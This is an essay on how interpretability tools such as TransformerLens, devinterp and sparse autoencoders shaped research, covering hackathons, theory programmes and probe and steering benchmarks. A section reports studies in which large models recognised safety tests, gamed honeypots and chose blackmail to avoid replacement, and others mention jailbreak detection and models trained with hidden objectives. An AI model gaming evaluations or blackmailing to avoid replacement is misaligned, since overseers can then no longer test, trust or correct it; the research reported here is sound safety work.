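Tools and teaching also depend on each other. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating the course. Nanda wrote there that open-source tooling is very useful for speeding up work outside large organisations. Both know the field well, and both have a stake in the library. If McDougall is right, some of the benefit that students attribute to ARENA's teaching comes from TransformerLens, and no survey of students could separate the two.

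### Weekend projects

Hackathons last only a few days, so the projects that succeed in them must get from idea to test within that time. Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons, ran one on interpretability with Nanda. *Join the Interpretability Research Hackathon* invited teams of one to six people, including people who couldn't code, and promised them starter code templates. *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 25 entries.

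One hackathon entry examined ROME, a method for changing a fact stored in a language model. In *Results from the Interpretability Hackathon*, Nanda called the project "a clever minimal example" of a gap in the metrics that ROME's developers had used. So a small team can go from an idea to a useful criticism of published work in a weekend. At a later event, described in *Apart Hackathon* (2024), a team investigated whether latents can distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. The team used Goodfire's hosted sparse autoencoders, since training a suitable one would have taken the whole weekend.

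An average over such entries would be misleading because it leaves out the teams that gave up. Apart Research counted 485 reports from more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons on all subjects, or about one report for every ten people. Even allowing for teams, many participants seem to have submitted nothing.

Short deadlines also get people to write reports without any interpretability software. At a general AI safety hackathon in Colombia, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research, according to *Running the Bogota Hub*. Comparing this hackathon with the interpretability event wouldn't show how much TransformerLens helped, because the projects, judges and participants were all different.

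### A study that would measure the effect

A randomised trial of modest cost could measure how much time the tools save. It would recruit 40 conceptual researchers who understand transformers and know some Python but haven't used an interpretability library. They would spend a week learning both ordinary PyTorch hooks and a library such as TransformerLens, so that unfamiliarity with either wouldn't skew the result.

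Each participant would then get eight half-day tasks in a random order. Each task would state a hypothesis about a model, and the organisers would already know the answer, either from careful earlier work or because they had planted the behaviour. A coin flip would decide whether the participant could use the library for that task. Everyone would have the same GPUs and coding agent. Banning agents would make the study less relevant to how people now work, and allowing them for only one group of tasks would make their effect hard to separate from the library's.

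To separate tools from mentoring, a second coin flip would decide whether an experienced researcher was available to answer questions:

| | No mentor | Mentor available |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks only | 80 tasks | 80 tasks |
| Interpretability library | 80 tasks | 80 tasks |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the library, and comparing the columns gives the effect of the mentor. Selection can't explain either difference, because the same people work in all four conditions.

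The clock would stop only when the participant submitted a correct conclusion with evidence for it. Graders who didn't know which tools the participant had used would judge the submissions. A wrong answer would count as an unfinished task, and the organisers would record how confident the participant was. Otherwise a library that led people to make unnoticed mistakes faster would look like a success.

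Screen recordings would show where the time went. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With similar labels for coding, waiting, designing and checking, the organisers could calculate f and s instead of guessing them. Interviews could help the organisers choose realistic tasks. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes a project that asks researchers about their difficulties with interpretability methods.

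The number of tasks depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If completion times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, their logarithms have a standard deviation σ of about 0.7. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true speed-up of k, each row needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / (ln k)²

tasks. That is 16 for a doubling of speed, 61 for a speed-up of 1.43 and 155 for one of 1.25. The proposed study has 160 tasks in each row, so it could detect any of these. It couldn't say much about whether a library is more useful with a mentor than without one, because detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many tasks. Repeated tasks by one person aren't fully independent either, so these figures are a guide and not a guarantee.

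Some programmers declined to take part in METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It has since proposed shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. The interpretability trial would use all three, and newcomers to the libraries should object less to working without a library. At $150 an hour, paying 40 people for four eight-hour days would cost $192,000, excluding the training week and the staff.

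Fixed tasks leave out coming up with a hypothesis, and four days is too short to see a library break after an update. The organisers could follow participants for the next six months, give a randomly chosen half free access to a hosted service, and count the ideas each person tests. Unlike the timed tasks, this would include experiments that people wouldn't have attempted without the service.

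## Theorists who used existing tools and theorists who built their own

Three research programmes give some evidence of what happens when researchers start from their own theory instead of a set task. Each began with a mathematical idea about neural networks, and its researchers then had to find or write software to test it. Simplex, a research organisation, used TransformerLens to test a theory about activations. Timaeus, which studies how networks develop during training, wrote a library for sampling weights. A group that began at Apollo Research and moved to Goodfire wrote software for splitting weights into parts.

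These histories suggest that existing tools are enough when a theory predicts something about the activations of a standard model, but not enough when it concerns weights, training or a new training objective.

### Belief-state geometry

A hypothetical machine produces binary digits in a repeating cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who knows this rule but starts listening partway through has to work out where in the cycle the machine is. The machine is a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states determine which symbols appear.

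The observer's belief is a list of three probabilities, one for each stage of the cycle, and each starts at 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. The fixed 1 would produce it every time and the random digit half the time, so the two explanations get weights of 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. The random digit comes next in the first case, and the fixed 0 in the second.

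Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the general rule as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the old belief and x is the new symbol. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of producing x while moving from each state to each other state. **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

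| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the one after it. That later digit is certain to be a 0 after the sequence 0, 1, but is a 0 only a quarter of the time after 1, 0.

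Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would still keep such beliefs distinct, and that a linear map could recover them from its residual stream. This was not certain, because a transformer can attend to every earlier token and so could in principle recompute the belief when needed, whereas a network with a running memory must preserve the distinction or lose it.

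For the main experiment, they chose a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, because its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-entry residual stream on sequences of ten tokens. It had roughly 140,000 parameters, about a thousandth of GPT-2 Small's. There are only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such sequences, so the correct belief for each is easy to calculate. They then fitted an ordinary linear regression, b ≈ Wa + c, to predict the belief b from the activation a. The fitted points closely resembled the predicted fractal.

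A regression on 64 numbers might find a shape that isn't there, so they ran controls. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, which left the fractal intact, the regression put every activation at the centre of the triangle. The fractal still appeared in the other 80% of the data when they fitted the regression on 20%.

A second process, RRXOR, has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token forecast. No single layer contained the predicted geometry, but all the layers joined did. Distances between beliefs in the model matched the true distances well (R² = 0.95) and differences in the next-token forecast poorly (R² = 0.31), so the model was storing more than its next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the stored beliefs to compute new ones.

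The researchers report that they created the networks and did the analysis with TransformerLens, but wrote their own scripts to train the models, in a package called epsilon-transformers.

Neither founder of Simplex was a machine learning engineer. In episode 36 of AXRP (2024), Adam Shai described his previous job training rats in a neuroscience laboratory, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, said that machine learning hadn't been his strength. The paper doesn't specify who wrote which code, but Shai wrote in a forum comment that he had run the early RRXOR analysis across layers. They weren't technical novices, though. Riechers has a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering and spent part of early 2024 at MATS among people who knew machine learning well.

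In the interview, released in September 2024, Riechers said he had started talking to Shai almost a year earlier. Shai (2024) announced the Mess3 result in a post on 16 April, roughly half a year after those first conversations. Both men began the research on the side while still in academia, and by the time of the post Shai was an affiliate of PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation.

A lack of software probably didn't hold them back. Shai had come across the theory, computational mechanics, about eight years earlier but had never found a way to apply it. Both men at first thought it irrelevant to transformers, because it describes systems that evolve over time and a transformer has no running memory, until they saw that the beliefs could evolve along the text instead. They then tried "the smallest possible thing" they could, Riechers recalled in Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025).

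Other people soon built on the experiment. At a hackathon less than seven weeks after the announcement, one entrant found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Another entrant set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. This second entry exposed a gap in the theory, which implies that the information should be somewhere in the network but doesn't explain why ordinary training stores it in a form that linear regression can recover.

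Simplex has since made more detailed predictions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues also predict attention patterns and the vectors that attention heads write to the residual stream. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two interacting agents. It proves that beliefs about the two parts of such a system stay separate if they start out uncorrelated. If each part has ten states, a model could then store 20 numbers instead of the 100 that a joint belief normally takes, without losing information.

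The theory is harder to apply to a real language model because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there are no correct beliefs to fit. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for the geometry in Gemma 2 9B. He was an independent researcher with funding and computing from Simplex, and he had to develop a new pipeline to search for candidate shapes. His evidence is preliminary.

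### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the data equally well. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how large the set of these settings is. The local learning coefficient measures the set's size around one trained network.

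Let w* be the trained parameters, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

leaving out a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

With a single parameter and a loss of w², the good settings run from −√ε to √ε, a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the valley is flatter, the width is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Adding a second parameter with no effect on the loss would not change λ. The LLC is therefore a kind of count of the parameters that affect the loss, with ordinary parameters counting as a half and partly redundant ones as less.

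*Patterning* (2026) explains why this should matter for how networks learn. Among solutions with the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the smallest LLC, which is the simplest by this measure. Networks don't learn by Bayesian inference, so applying this result to real training is a hypothesis. The hypothesis suggests that the LLC should change when a network switches from one kind of solution to another. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites several studies in which changes in the LLC coincided with changes in a model's behaviour.

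Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for the exact value, but only for models with two parameters. For real networks, researchers let the parameters wander near w* and measure how much the loss rises on average:

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*).

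The number nβ sets how strongly the parameters are pulled toward low loss. In an ordinary valley, each direction in which the loss rises adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, however steep the rise, and a flat direction adds nothing. Multiplying the total increase by nβ therefore gives a half for each direction in which the loss rises. For example, if nβ is 30 and the average loss is 3.2 instead of 3.0, the estimate is 30 × 0.2 = 6.

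Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics moves the parameters around w*. Each step takes them a little way down the gradient, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. The process resembles a training loop that never settles. TransformerLens and nnsight were built to run a model with fixed weights and report or edit its activations. Their hooks are little help here, because the weights change at every step and the activations don't matter.

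*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimator for the coefficient and tested it on deep linear networks, where the correct value is known from theory. One batch of tests used 99 networks of about 1,000 parameters, with 10,000 sampling steps each. Timaeus later reported accurate estimates for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. There is no record of when work on the estimator began, so the time from idea to test is unknown.

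Timaeus put the method into a library, devinterp, and the people who wrote the software were also doing the research. The library lists Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and George Wang as the main contributors to an earlier version, and all three also co-wrote *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads in a two-layer model and found a previously unidentified circuit.

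Even with a finished library, the measurement is not routine. In early documentation, Timaeus called estimation "more of an art than a science" and warned users to expect "some time and pain". *The Local Learning Coefficient* had found that the right step size varies between models, and between regions of the same model. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step sizes for five experiments differ by a factor of up to 300. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) still calibrated its settings on single attention heads, then scaled them by hand for larger parts of a model, in a grid of 49,588 estimates.

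With badly chosen settings, the sampler may return a plausible but wrong number before it has explored the valley. The method has no theoretical guarantee of convergence, and most networks have no known answer to check against. devinterp returns the loss at every step, so a user can at least see whether it is still rising.

### Parameter decomposition

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn to imitate the activations that pass through a model. One researcher at Goodfire objected that such methods reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset, and not so much the computations". Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the first paper on the method, writes a network's parameters as a sum,

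θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

in which any one input should need only a few of the parts.

The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of one matrix whose only nonzero entry is the 2 and another whose only nonzero entry is the 3. For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) with or without the second part. For the input (0, 1), only the second part affects the output. Real weight matrices don't divide so neatly, and they may contain more parts than they have rows or columns. The hypothesis is that a sparse division still exists and that each part does a job people can understand.

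*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the first method as impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun did most of the work on its replacement at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, before moving to Goodfire. The replacement still worked mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

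Their method trains the parts together with a second network, which estimates how important each part is for a given input. If the importance is g, the method multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays in full. A part with g = 0 may stay, disappear or do anything in between, and the model's output should hardly change. Training rewards a division that passes this test while marking as few parts as possible as important.

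The 2025 version chose r at random. On larger models, random choices missed serious failures, so the newer version uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging r. Idle parts add a little positive and negative noise to the output, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted search would be unfair because it could tailor r to each text, keeping all the positive noise and removing all the negative. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same r for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it has to find faults that affect many texts.

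No library for reading activations could run this experiment. The dimensions they list for the second network imply about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the model under study. They report a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieved under standard training. They also report finding parts of attention layers that do one job across several heads, and they could change which emoticons the model predicts by editing a single part by hand.

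This programme has the clearest record of who did what. Braun and Oliver Clive-Griffin managed the codebase equally. Bushnaq devised the adversarial test, with some input from Linda Linsefors, and also spent time tuning settings. But Clive-Griffin thought of carrying the damaging choices over from one training batch to the next, and Braun contributed another part of the same procedure. The method "underwent significant iteration" in response to experiments, so a theorist who had handed over a specification and waited for the code would have got an earlier, worse version.

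The group took 15 months to get from its first paper, in January 2025, to the small language model, in April 2026. There is no record of how long the group worked before the first paper.

### Where the rule fails

| Programme | Subject of the theory | Software | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-state geometry | Activations of a small transformer | TransformerLens, plus the team's training scripts | About half a year from the first conversations to a public result |
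| Singular learning theory | The loss around the trained weights | devinterp | Unknown start; estimator published in August 2023 |
| Parameter decomposition | Parts of the weights | The team's own libraries | Unknown start; 15 months from the first paper to a small language model |

The times can't be compared fairly, because they are measured from different starting points and the results differ in difficulty. The sample is also biased towards success, since theorists who gave up for lack of software left no papers to compare. And every team included people who could program, so the three histories don't show what a theorist who can't program would have achieved.

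The three cases broadly fit the rule, with several exceptions in the details. Simplex had to train its own models but didn't need a new kind of software, because the objective was ordinary next-token prediction and the models were tiny. Training became a major engineering task only when the theory also required a new method for updating the weights, with settings that nobody yet knew how to choose.

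Theories about weights don't always need new software. Piotrowski and colleagues predict a model's embedding vectors, which are parameters, so any library that loads the model can read them directly. Timaeus and the Goodfire group needed their own code because they had to search through possible weights, or possible ways of dividing them.

Levinson's project is an exception in the other direction, because he had to build a pipeline even though he was studying the activations of a standard model, which free tools can supply in minutes. In the Mess3 experiment, every input had a correct belief, so a linear regression could test the theory. For ordinary text, someone first has to find a shape worth testing, and a library that exposes activations doesn't find one.

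The most important exception is devinterp. Version 2.0, described in PyPI's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, is credited to ten people. It accepts models from Hugging Face and TransformerLens, can restrict sampling to a single attention head in more than 85 types of model, and includes an example that estimates the LLC of Qwen2.5-0.5B. A theorist with an idea about the LLC of a standard language model can now start with an existing tool and use published checkpoints to follow the LLC through training. Parameter decomposition may also be becoming easier to do with existing tools. Its developers have released their code, and other researchers have applied the 2025 method to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

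The first group to test a theory about weights therefore does most of the engineering work. Later groups can reuse the code, although they still have to learn how to choose the settings for the LLC.

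## Which research questions the tools favoured

A theorist who wants to estimate a language model's learning coefficient can now install devinterp, but the first people who wanted to do this had to write the code themselves. If enough researchers choose projects that free tools make easier, those tools will affect which questions researchers study as well as how quickly they answer them.

One argument is that tools have narrowed interpretability research by making some experiments far easier to run than others. On this view, researchers who are short of engineers choose the easier experiments, so published work clusters around what the tools do well, even if other questions matter more.

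A theorist might have to choose between a question about activations and one about weights. In an example with invented numbers, answering the first is worth 3 units of value and takes 2 weeks with an existing library, while answering the second is worth 10 but takes 20 weeks because the theorist has to write new software. The theorist studies activations, since that yields 1.5 units a week rather than 0.5. With an engineer who could cut the 20 weeks to 5, the question about weights would yield 2 units a week and the theorist would switch. Both choices are sensible, but a field of theorists without engineers would neglect the more valuable question.

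The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an earlier form of this argument in a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery". In her terms, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic theory by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did poorly until people began running them on GPUs, which companies had designed for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

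An interpretability library takes months to write, while a new kind of chip takes years and a great deal of money, so researchers should find it easier to escape the limits of existing software than those of existing hardware. But if the available tools influence which questions interpretability researchers study at all, researchers without engineers should choose questions the tools support more often than well-staffed laboratories do, and their choices should shift when new tools come out.

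### The models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers, providing the most direct evidence on which models researchers choose. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, an exam on which guessing gives 25%. The team took the papers from an existing review of interpretability research and estimated any missing model scores from the model's nearest neighbours.

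The survey counts only the largest open-weight model in each paper, so a paper with nearly all its work on GPT-2 and one check on a 70-billion-parameter model would count as a study of the larger model. Research may therefore rely on weak models more than the survey indicates.

Engineering barriers only partly explain this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that a laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that larger models are much harder to study. That is a good reason to avoid models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but it doesn't explain a preference for models that score below 40%. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60%, fits on a single GPU at about 15 gigabytes, and loads with the same few lines of code as GPT-2. Papers from early 2023 couldn't have used it, and projects already under way would have been slow to switch.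 Still, tutorials and earlier findings on GPT-2 probably kept researchers using it as much as the engineering barriers did.

The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, when few researchers had used a hosted service. The European pilot of NDIF's system gives limited evidence of which models researchers choose when someone else hosts a large one. Heithoff and colleagues offered a 70-billion-parameter model, but participants mostly chose GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. When the organisers asked what to add, participants requested compact models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, though some also wanted models larger than any on offer.

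This suggests that engineering was not the only obstacle. However, the pilot hadn't removed all the difficulties of using the larger model. Models split over several GPUs sometimes crashed, and saving activations was slow. Saving the full residual stream of the 70-billion-parameter model produces five times as much data per token as the smaller one, because it has 80 layers of 8,192 numbers rather than 32 layers of 4,096. Working mainly on a small model can also be good practice, since a careful researcher might debug an experiment on GPT-2 for a week and then run it once on the large model.

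### A behaviour that smaller models didn't show

Whether small models are a problem depends on the research question. People who study them usually hope their findings will carry over to other models. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review of the field, call this the universality hypothesis: similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. They would expect efforts to understand language models to be practically doomed if it were false. But even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't cover GPT-2 and a modern chat model a thousand times its size, because neither the networks nor their training data are similar.

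In March 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported a result that depended on which models they tested. They looked for evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves better because it has recognised a safety test. They gave models honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. GLM-5, with about 745 billion parameters, showed signs of gaming them. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, showed evaluation awareness, meaning that its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. They didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models.

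The two large models also differed. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, Kimi K2.5 mentioned in roughly a quarter of runs that it might be in a test. It was about as likely to choose blackmail in those runs as in the others, so its awareness didn't seem to affect its behaviour. Studying how awareness leads to gaming requires a model that shows both, which currently means something like GLM-5. The institute's team later studied this by adding steering vectors to GLM-5's activations to suppress the awareness, an approach Anthropic had tried on its own model.

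Size probably isn't the whole explanation. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave several large Chinese models a version of the same Anthropic test. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on its measure of evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39%. Both are very large, so training probably accounts for much of the difference. A smaller model with the right training might show the behaviour too, and would be much easier to study. But researchers couldn't have discovered the behaviour by studying GPT-2, because it can't follow the instructions in such a test.

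### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The narrowing argument also applies to methods. After Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, anyone could download a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for any layer of two Gemma 2 models, and many researchers did. If researchers used SAEs because these were freely available and not because they were the best method, simpler methods should match or outperform SAEs on ordinary tasks.

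DeepMind's interpretability team ran such a test and published the results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contained a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's refusals). They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries.

They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, with the harmful ones from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. They added four kinds of jailbreak to some of the harmful prompts and also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking for the text to be repeated in capitals.

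They expected SAEs to do well on this second set. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activation, including accidental ones that hold only in the training data. A probe restricted to a few latents with clear meanings is less able to use accidental patterns, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

A linear probe was better at detecting harmful prompts of an unfamiliar kind than probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. It scored 0.999 on those prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. A probe that used the single best latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

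Part of the reason is that the SAEs lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A good score on familiar prompts therefore doesn't show that an SAE has kept the information a probe needs on unfamiliar ones.

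The team offered several explanations and couldn't choose between them. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. Or it may represent intent this way, and current SAEs may be bad at finding those concepts. The team described the difficulty as "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". A free tool could similarly lead researchers across a field to look for questions that suit it.

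Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had meanwhile compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets. SAE probes rarely won, even in conditions that ought to favour them, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The team had published more encouraging early results a few months before, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they described the new results as "substantially more negative". That change is a good reason to be cautious about early successes with any new tool.

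These two studies are less independent than they seem, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. However, DeepMind had used a huge amount of computing power to build Gemma Scope and would have benefited from a positive result.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Stanford University, reached a similar conclusion about steering in *AxBench*. They tested whether methods could make a model write about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and whether the methods could detect that concept in a text.

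Each concept had 144 short examples, half of which contained the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote that half for less than $0.00006 per example, so the training data for a concept cost less than a cent. The detection test also included harder cases, in which a related word appeared with a different meaning.

One of the simple methods is called difference-in-means. The researcher averages the activations from texts with the concept, averages those from texts without it, and subtracts:

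direction = average with the concept − average without it.

If the average activations are (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, the direction is their difference, (2, 0). To detect the concept, the researcher multiplies matching entries of a new activation and this direction, then adds the results. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. Anyone who can use TransformerLens can write this in a few lines of code.

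To score the steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and counted the total as 0 if any of them was 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" until the text falls apart.

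Prompting was the best way to steer a model to talk about a concept, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means did better than SAEs at steering and was also among the best methods for detection, where SAEs again weren't competitive.

The benchmark favours the other methods in one respect. They learn from labelled examples of the concept, while an SAE learns without labels and someone has to work out afterwards what each latent means. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. If a description is wrong, the SAE steers towards something else and scores low, even if the latent is useful.

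In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made this part of the test fairer by using labelled examples to select and describe the latents, then running AxBench again. The SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen accurately call this a partial rebuttal. It shows that SAEs contain good steering directions and that the automatic descriptions were often the weak point. But a researcher who already has labelled examples could get a direction from them by simple subtraction, without downloading an SAE.

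### Using SAEs to find things nobody was looking for

In both tests, the researcher knows the concept in advance, such as harmful intent or a bridge. People who still use SAEs mainly want them for discovery, when they don't know which concept matters and so can't label the examples a linear probe needs.

Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE latents best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other differences in format before running the main comparison, which meant the linear probe benefited from what the team had learned from the SAEs. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

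But Kantamneni and colleagues found, without SAEs, similar faults in datasets. They ran a trained linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the passages that scored highest. If those passages were all questions, for example, the fault would be obvious. In another study, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. SAEs helped, but ordinary semantic search, which finds texts with related meanings, was a good alternative.

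SAEs have a practical advantage that has little to do with their accuracy. Others have already trained them and described their latents, so a researcher can inspect a dataset in an afternoon. Smith and colleagues add that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under study. A researcher with a question about the data can run that data through Gemma 2 with its free SAEs before training something on a different, larger model. This is a good use of the tool for someone without an engineer, and it doesn't require SAEs to find the model's true concepts.

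### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

After these results, DeepMind's team reduced its work on improving SAEs. It planned to study how further training changes a model, models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and models that write out their reasoning. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, though they expected to keep using them. One of these colleagues was Nanda, who had written TransformerLens and helped run this project.

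In December 2025, the team described a broader change in its approach, which it called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. It had previously hoped to reverse-engineer models in detail, but now proposed to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on a task with a clear result. A researcher who follows this advice picks the tool last, which is nearly the opposite of how people behave according to the narrowing argument.

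The same month, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, with over a trillion parameters of SAEs and transcoders. So the supply of free SAEs grew enormously after the people making them had lowered their expectations. A reasonable explanation is that the new release uses Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had described as an encouraging sign, and gives much more attention to chat models. But a newcomer who judges a method by how much is free to download would conclude that DeepMind was more enthusiastic about SAEs than ever.

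The most realistic way for free tools to mislead a conceptual researcher may be by outlasting the priorities of the laboratory that funded them. A laboratory can change its priorities in a month, but the models, tutorials and websites it paid for stay online for years.

### Which came first, the question or the tool

Leading laboratories may also have caused the clustering directly, because other researchers follow what they do. Or developers may have built tools to meet existing demand, in which case tool counts would only reflect what researchers already wanted. Release dates can help separate these explanations.

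| Line of research | Early work | Free tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and patching activations | Anthropic relied on its internal tool, Garcon, by the end of 2021 | TransformerLens, 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Published work on small language models in autumn 2023 | Gemma Scope, 2024 |
| Attribution graphs | Anthropic published the method in March 2025 | circuit-tracer, May 2025 |
| Evaluation gaming in very large models | The UK AI Security Institute reported it in March 2026 | vLLM-Lens, April 2026 |
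| The Jacobian Lens on very large models | Researchers had published the method, and Neuronpedia offered it on its website | interp-engine, August 2026 |

In all five, the question or method came before the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tools determine what the field becomes interested in. It seems more likely that the tools were built to meet demand, often from one organisation. The institute behind vLLM-Lens wanted to study models that other tools couldn't run well, and Neuronpedia needed interp-engine for its own site.

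There is also good evidence that fashion contributed to the focus on SAEs. In April 2024, before anyone could download Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind listed its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. Anthropic was working on the same thing. Both had plenty of engineers, so a shortage of engineers can't be why they concentrated on one method. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them outside the big laboratories, also started early, publishing SAEs for two small Pythia models in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's paper.

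But the dates show only where a line of research began. Outsiders' work after a release is a better test of the narrowing argument, and here the evidence looks stronger. The AxBench group tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B at layers where Gemma Scope provides SAEs. Chanin used a Gemma Scope SAE to check whether SAE benchmarks are reliable, and the study that described feature absorption looked for it in Gemma Scope. Levinson searched Gemma 2 9B for belief geometries in 2026, when the model was two years old and many better open-weight models existed. None of these questions is about Gemma 2, but the researchers needed a model and Gemma 2 had the SAEs.

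Critics of SAEs also depended on released tools. AxBench took its layers and its list of concepts from DeepMind's release, so it couldn't show whether SAEs for another family of models would have done better or worse.

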